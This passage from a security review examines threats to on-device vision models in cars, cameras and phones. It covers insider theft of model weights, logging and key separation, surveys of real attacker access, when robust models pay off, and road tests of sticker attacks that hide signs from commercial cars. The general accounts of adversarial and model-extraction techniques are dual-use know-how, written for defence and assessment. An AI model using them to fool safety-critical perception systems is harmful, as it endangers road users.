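Nobody has measured p. If it were one in 1,000, the chance would be 93% for the 2,700 people with access to Apple's sensitive data and less than 3% for a group of 27. Reducing the number of people with access therefore lowers the risk by more than any of the five factors can show.

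The 93% is the chance that a corruptible person exists, but a recruiter still has to find that person. If half of employees reported an approach, a recruiter could make five approaches without being reported only about 3% of the time. That favours recruiters who already know a suitable employee, as Kriuchkov thought he did. Employees who decide on their own to take something, as Moniruzzaman did, do not run this risk, and they account for every completed theft among these cases.

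Assessors can include such estimates beside the score, but they will probably disagree about them. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to assign different points even for the ordinary factors. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who found that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

### Splitting access to the weights

Valeo already limited its code to the people who worked on it, but that could not stop a developer who needed the code every day from taking it. Access to weights is easier to limit, because programmers have to read source code to change it, while hardly anyone needs to read the millions of numbers in a network. Engineers can start training runs and tests on a server that keeps the weights and returns only the results.

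A maker that encrypts its weights can also give the encrypted files to one team and the key to another. An insider would then need an accomplice, and a recruiter would have to find two corruptible people without either of them reporting it. This slows work, especially when engineers need to investigate an urgent fault on an actual car computer, which may require a copy of the weights. Requiring two people to approve each copy would at least leave a record.

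The same separation would help against a network intruder, who would have to reach two systems, but it would not protect the copy in the car.

### Logs that someone reads

Valeo and Apple both had records that revealed the copying, but Valeo checked its records only after the screenshot. An automatic alert when an archive of 27,000 files was shared with a private account could have stopped Moniruzzaman before he started at Nvidia.

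Alerts based on file size would miss a small vision model. Valeo's archive was over 6 GB, whereas EfficientNet-B0 takes up about as much space as a few photographs. Car makers need to list the files that contain release models and record everyone who opens or copies them.

Moniruzzaman copied the code 140 days before he left Valeo, and Wang had accepted his new job four months before leaving Apple. A check of only the last few weeks before a resignation would have missed Moniruzzaman's theft, so checks should go back at least six months. Moniruzzaman also signed a checklist confirming that he had returned all of Valeo's data, which shows that such signatures offer little protection against someone prepared to lie.

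Some alerts will concern people who have done no harm. In 2020 Mohamed Shawki Elamir, another Valeo engineer who later joined Nvidia, emailed a Valeo document to his private address for a doctoral thesis that Valeo was sponsoring. The California court found no real dispute that he never used it after leaving Valeo. His email would have looked much like theft in the logs. If a company treats every alert as a crime, some employees will soon avoid its systems.

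### Code review and short-lived secrets

Code review guards against an insider who changes software, but it would not have stopped the plot at Tesla, where the employee was supposed to put malware directly on the network. Limits on what an ordinary account can install or run address that attack, in line with the least-privilege rule in Annex 5. A company that hires from a competitor also has reason to check where a new employee's code comes from. Nvidia could have avoided much of its dispute with Valeo by giving the work to engineers who had never dealt with Moniruzzaman.

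Short-lived secrets, which are passwords and keys that expire quickly, are most useful against a network breach, because a password stolen last month no longer works. They do little against insiders, who receive new credentials as part of their job. In Moniruzzaman's case, 17 minutes of access to the archive from a private account was enough.

Using a new key to encrypt the weights in each release would limit a leaked key to one version. Breier and Hou also suggest a different key for each vehicle, so that a key from one car cannot decrypt the weights in another. If an employee copies the weights before they are encrypted, neither measure helps, and only replacing the weights with new ones would.

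### Making it easy to report an offer

Tesla's employee did more to protect the company by reporting the offer than any technical measure did in these cases. Makers can encourage such reports by telling staff whom to call, promising not to punish anyone for having listened to an offer, and perhaps paying a reward. Even a generous reward would be small compared with the $4 million that the plotters hoped to extort. The promise should also cover suppliers and contractors.

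Restricting and monitoring access also changes the worked example. If two people had to approve every copy of the weights and each copy triggered an alert, the insider's window of opportunity would be rated difficult. The score would rise from 11 to 20, which means low attack feasibility. The network breach and the later car thief would then set the rating for the whole threat, at medium on the points that Breier and Hou list. A chip that resists voltage faults would then affect that rating, provided the maker had also secured its servers.

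## What real attackers have and do

DeepMTD, VeilNN and BMO all assume an attacker who has a copy of the model, and researchers usually test adversarial training against an attacker with every weight. A defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against weaker ones. But strong defences reduce accuracy, take computing time and cost money, so a manufacturer has reason to ask how many attackers have the weights and how many of those would use them.

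### What companies think outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruiting them between April and July 2023 through social media and online groups for machine-learning engineers. Just over half had a model in production, and 9.2% (about 25 people) worked for car makers or their suppliers.

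Each respondent chose one project and answered an anonymous 43-question questionnaire. Several questions covered what access a third party could get to the training data and to the model's weights, inputs and outputs.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
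| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

Grosse and colleagues compared the respondents' answers with what research papers assume about six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, model stealing and membership inference. Every attack was possible against some of the respondents' systems. But a white-box adversarial attack, which needs both the weights and a way to submit inputs, was possible for only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people. An adversarial attack that doesn't need the weights was possible for 34.6%.

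One survey found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. Of 16 papers on poisoning (tampering with training data), 13 assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data, but at most 10.7% of respondents took that large a share of their data from public sources. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 26 need more than 1,000 queries, which about 24% of respondents would allow.

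Reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 raises the share of systems it could reach only from about 24% to about 29%, because companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues want researchers to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, which could reach up to 44.4% of systems.

For on-device vision, the 4.1% is probably much too low. Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. A developer whose model sits inside a phone app may well call it closed because the company never published it, but Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the apps they examined left their models unprotected. Anyone who buys a camera can also show it as many pictures as they like, whatever access its maker would have reported.

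The survey found no significant link between how much respondents knew about AI security and how much access outsiders had. That access seems to depend on the kind of product a company sells, and a company that sells cameras has to give customers the hardware.

### Attackers who take the cheap route

Even an attacker who could get the weights may have an easier way to attack the system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that criminals mostly use simple tricks, so companies see little reason to defend against the sophisticated attacks in research papers. The idea came from a 2022 seminar where industry participants kept remarking that "real attackers guess", and the team includes researchers from Meta and Norton.

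"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. The paper also examines data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

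In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the attack that used fewer queries may have taken more time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human work.

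Real systems also contain more than a model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and a spammer must get past all of them without immediate feedback on what worked. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore conclude that threat models should describe the whole system and estimate what each attack costs. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

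This is good evidence that low-effort attacks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently accepted it. The incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a driver whose car misses a stop sign will usually blame dirt or bad light. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this on their final slides, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

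Their cases also concern websites and spam, where an attacker can change almost everything. The clearest criminal case in machine vision fits their argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The criminals stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfakes to seem like live people responding, and obtained $77 million. They didn't have to find a weakness in the model's arithmetic, because they showed it the faces it was supposed to accept. Keen Lab's lane attack on a Tesla likewise began with squares researchers placed by hand.

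### When a hardened model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues go on to ask when a company should pay for a robust model, one that an attacker can't easily fool. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy that a robust one gives up. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, c_n the cost of an ordinary mistake and c_a the cost of a mistake that an attacker caused. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The expected costs per input are

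ordinary model: c_n (1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: [c_n (1 − p) + c_a p] (1 − A + z)

The robust model is cheaper when

c_a / c_n > (1 − p) z / [p (A − z)].

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a robust model is worth having only when z < pA, where z is the accuracy it loses, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. In the paper's example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one point. Robust image classifiers usually lose several points.

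The result changes a great deal with the product. Suppose a robust model gives up five points of accuracy:

| Product | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Share of inputs that are attacks | How much worse a successful attack must be than an ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face check for a bank | 95% | 1 in 100 | 5.5 times |
| Traffic-sign reader | 96.6% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 55,000 times |

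Losing an account to a fraudster costs a bank far more than 5.5 times as much as wrongly turning away a customer, who can try again, so hardening the face check is easily worthwhile if it works. The threshold for the sign reader is very high, but attacks could do enough harm to meet it, because drivers correct most ordinary misreadings without noticing, while an attacker can choose the junction where a missed stop sign does the most harm.

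The shares of attacks in the table are guesses, and nobody has measured them for cars. Raff and colleagues suggest that companies check a random sample of their model's predictions, which would put an upper limit on p. If a car maker checked n pictures and found no attacks, it could be 95% confident that p was below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million would therefore take about three million pictures. A large manufacturer could collect that many, but it would have to upload them from customers' cars.

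Even a measured p could change quickly, although it is fixed in the formula. A sticker on a busy road affects every passing car that runs the same model, and if someone published the design, copies could appear on many roads within days. A company that waited for attacks to become common would then have to train and test a robust model in a hurry.

Raff and colleagues also count the extra computation needed for training, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. A maker with a static model trains it only once for the whole fleet, so for a small sign reader the loss of accuracy matters more than the extra computation.

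They advise most companies to leave robust models for later and to reduce the risk in other ways, such as extra checks outside the model or regular retraining. They call white-box attacks on the average company impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. They make exceptions for companies whose data has already been stolen and for products that ship to users who can take them apart. Their example of such a product is the antivirus program Cylance. Outsiders could reverse-engineer the list it used to avoid false alarms, then add text from that list to a malicious file to make it look harmless. Cameras, phones and cars all fall under this second exception, so the low share of attacks is the only part of the argument that could justify their makers in leaving robust models for later.

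### Why weak tests mislead

How likely an attack is should influence whether a company pays for a defence, but it is a poor guide to testing the defence once it exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven of them. Those seven had mostly made gradients hard to use without making the network harder to fool.

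For example, if a device rounds each pixel to one of eight levels before classifying the picture, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero. A tester who relies on gradients would conclude that no attack exists. But an attacker can leave the rounding out when computing the gradient, then check whether the finished picture still fools the device. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, which is reasonable to demand for a car because it stays in use for many years. Weak tests can also rank models in the wrong order, as surrogate attacks did with the phone classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested.

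An attacker who never computes a gradient may still find the same weakness as one who does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models the attacker without gradients as running the same kind of search, but picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best one. On this view, gradients mainly reduce the number of attempts needed. A defence that only slows down guessing will fail against a patient attacker, or one who buys a finished attack from someone else.

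Laboratory tests can also overstate how well attacks work. Studies of black-box attacks have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud image-recognition services and found them less effective than those studies had suggested. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in their experiments.

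The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles imply. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a cheap defence against unskilled attackers can be worth using. The maker still needs a strong test to know that the defence stops only those attackers, and shouldn't describe it to customers as protection against all attackers.

### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

Researchers cite stickers on road signs more often than any other attack, but for years hardly anyone had tried them on cars people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. Two later papers also tested one car each.

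Wang and colleagues tested four cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They don't name the cars, but estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold there in 2023, compared with at most 3.8% for earlier tests. They chose published attacks that had worked on printed signs and had carried over from one research model to another, since these seemed most likely to work on a car whose system was unknown.

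They first had to rule out that they had copied the attacks badly. The table compares their copies with the original papers, using the same research models and distances.

| Published attack | Success in the original paper | Success of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Only two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car worked on the road. Poor reproduction doesn't explain this, because the reproduced attacks were about as good as the originals or better. The results in the original papers predicted the successes no better than the failures. For one of the two combinations that worked, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

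With only thirty combinations, two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 22%, if the combinations are treated as independent trials. The average would also do little to reassure the manufacturer of an affected car, because its customers face an attack that always works.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is how long cars keep signs in memory. Ordinary object tracking forgets a sign within about three seconds, but the commercial systems kept it until the car had passed. They calculate that this can make the success rates of faking a sign and hiding one differ by 93.8 points or more. The memory can also remove nearly all the benefit of improving an attack. One design feature seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 points, but added only about one point once they accounted for the memory.

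Wang and colleagues road-tested only attacks that hide signs, because a hidden sign defeats the system's purpose most directly. But the system's memory makes hiding a real sign harder than making a fake one appear, so a fake speed limit on a poster might succeed much more often than the 6.67% they measured.

Phone apps have held up less well. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a team that ran ten real apps, recorded their outputs and trained substitute models on them. The team's adversarial examples fooled the apps 66.6% of the time. Another team worked out which public model each app's developer had started from, and reported a success rate of 71.7%. An attacker can usually give an app a picture file and read the result at once, whereas a sticker has to work through a camera in a moving car, on a system that gives hardly any feedback. A black-box threat model with few queries therefore fairly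 describes a stranger attacking a car, but it badly understates what someone can do to an app on their own phone.

### Theft defences without safety defences

Defence research hasn't followed these differences closely. For their May 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and selected 17 papers that attack on-device models and 44 that defend them. The other 10 of the 71 papers they reviewed are earlier surveys.

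| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Exhausting the device, for instance its battery | 1 | 0 |

The counts for defences add up to 43, one short of the total. Theft accounts for 24% of the attack papers and 61% of the defence papers. The review's abstract rounds the 61% down to half, and its conclusion rounds it up to two thirds. With only 17 attack papers, a single paper changes a share by six points, but a change that small could not explain a row with six attacks and no defence.

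The search terms partly explain that row. The reviewers included the word "adversarial" when searching for attacks. For defences, they used general words such as "defence" along with "trusted execution", "obfuscation", "model protection" and "differential privacy", but not "robustness" or "adversarial training". The search could easily have missed a paper on making a small network robust. DeepMTD and Sardino appeared within the review's period and defend on-device vision against adversarial examples, but neither is among the 44.

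The sorting rule has the opposite effect, because the reviewers classified each paper by its main technique instead of its purpose. REOM counts as theft, although Zhou and colleagues built it to compute adversarial examples. REDLC, a tool that rebuilds models from compiled code, does too, although its developers also used it to fool the models. If both papers moved to the adversarial row, that row would contain eight of the 17 attack papers and the theft row two.

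Some of the attention to model theft is justified, because a customer can copy a model from a device but not from a well-run server. This makes theft a natural problem for researchers who specialise in devices. A larger field studies defences against adversarial examples, mostly without regard to where the model runs. Keeping the weights secret also makes white-box attacks harder, so a theft defence gives some protection against attacks that make a model misread signs.

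Other evidence suggests that habit influences which defences researchers study. Twenty-eight of the 44 defences either split a model around a trusted execution environment or improve the environment itself. The technology is mature, and researchers can measure the slowdown and the accuracy of a stolen copy in the laboratory, whereas testing a sticker properly requires a car and a road.

The weights are also often less valuable than this effort implies. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model is usually worth the trouble, because the thief could build one instead, and a thief who relies on stealing will always be a version behind. Copying a file from a phone is much easier than the thefts they have in mind, but their point about the copy's value still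 holds.

Theft deserves this much attention where a model is hard to replace, as with liveness checks. For cars and home cameras, the emphasis on theft looks more like habit, reinforced by the fact that a manufacturer bears the loss of a stolen model itself, while a misread sign mostly hurts other people. Judging by the survey and the road tests, outsiders without the weights seem to be the more common attackers. Hiding the model is at best a partial defence against them, because they can design stickers using public models.
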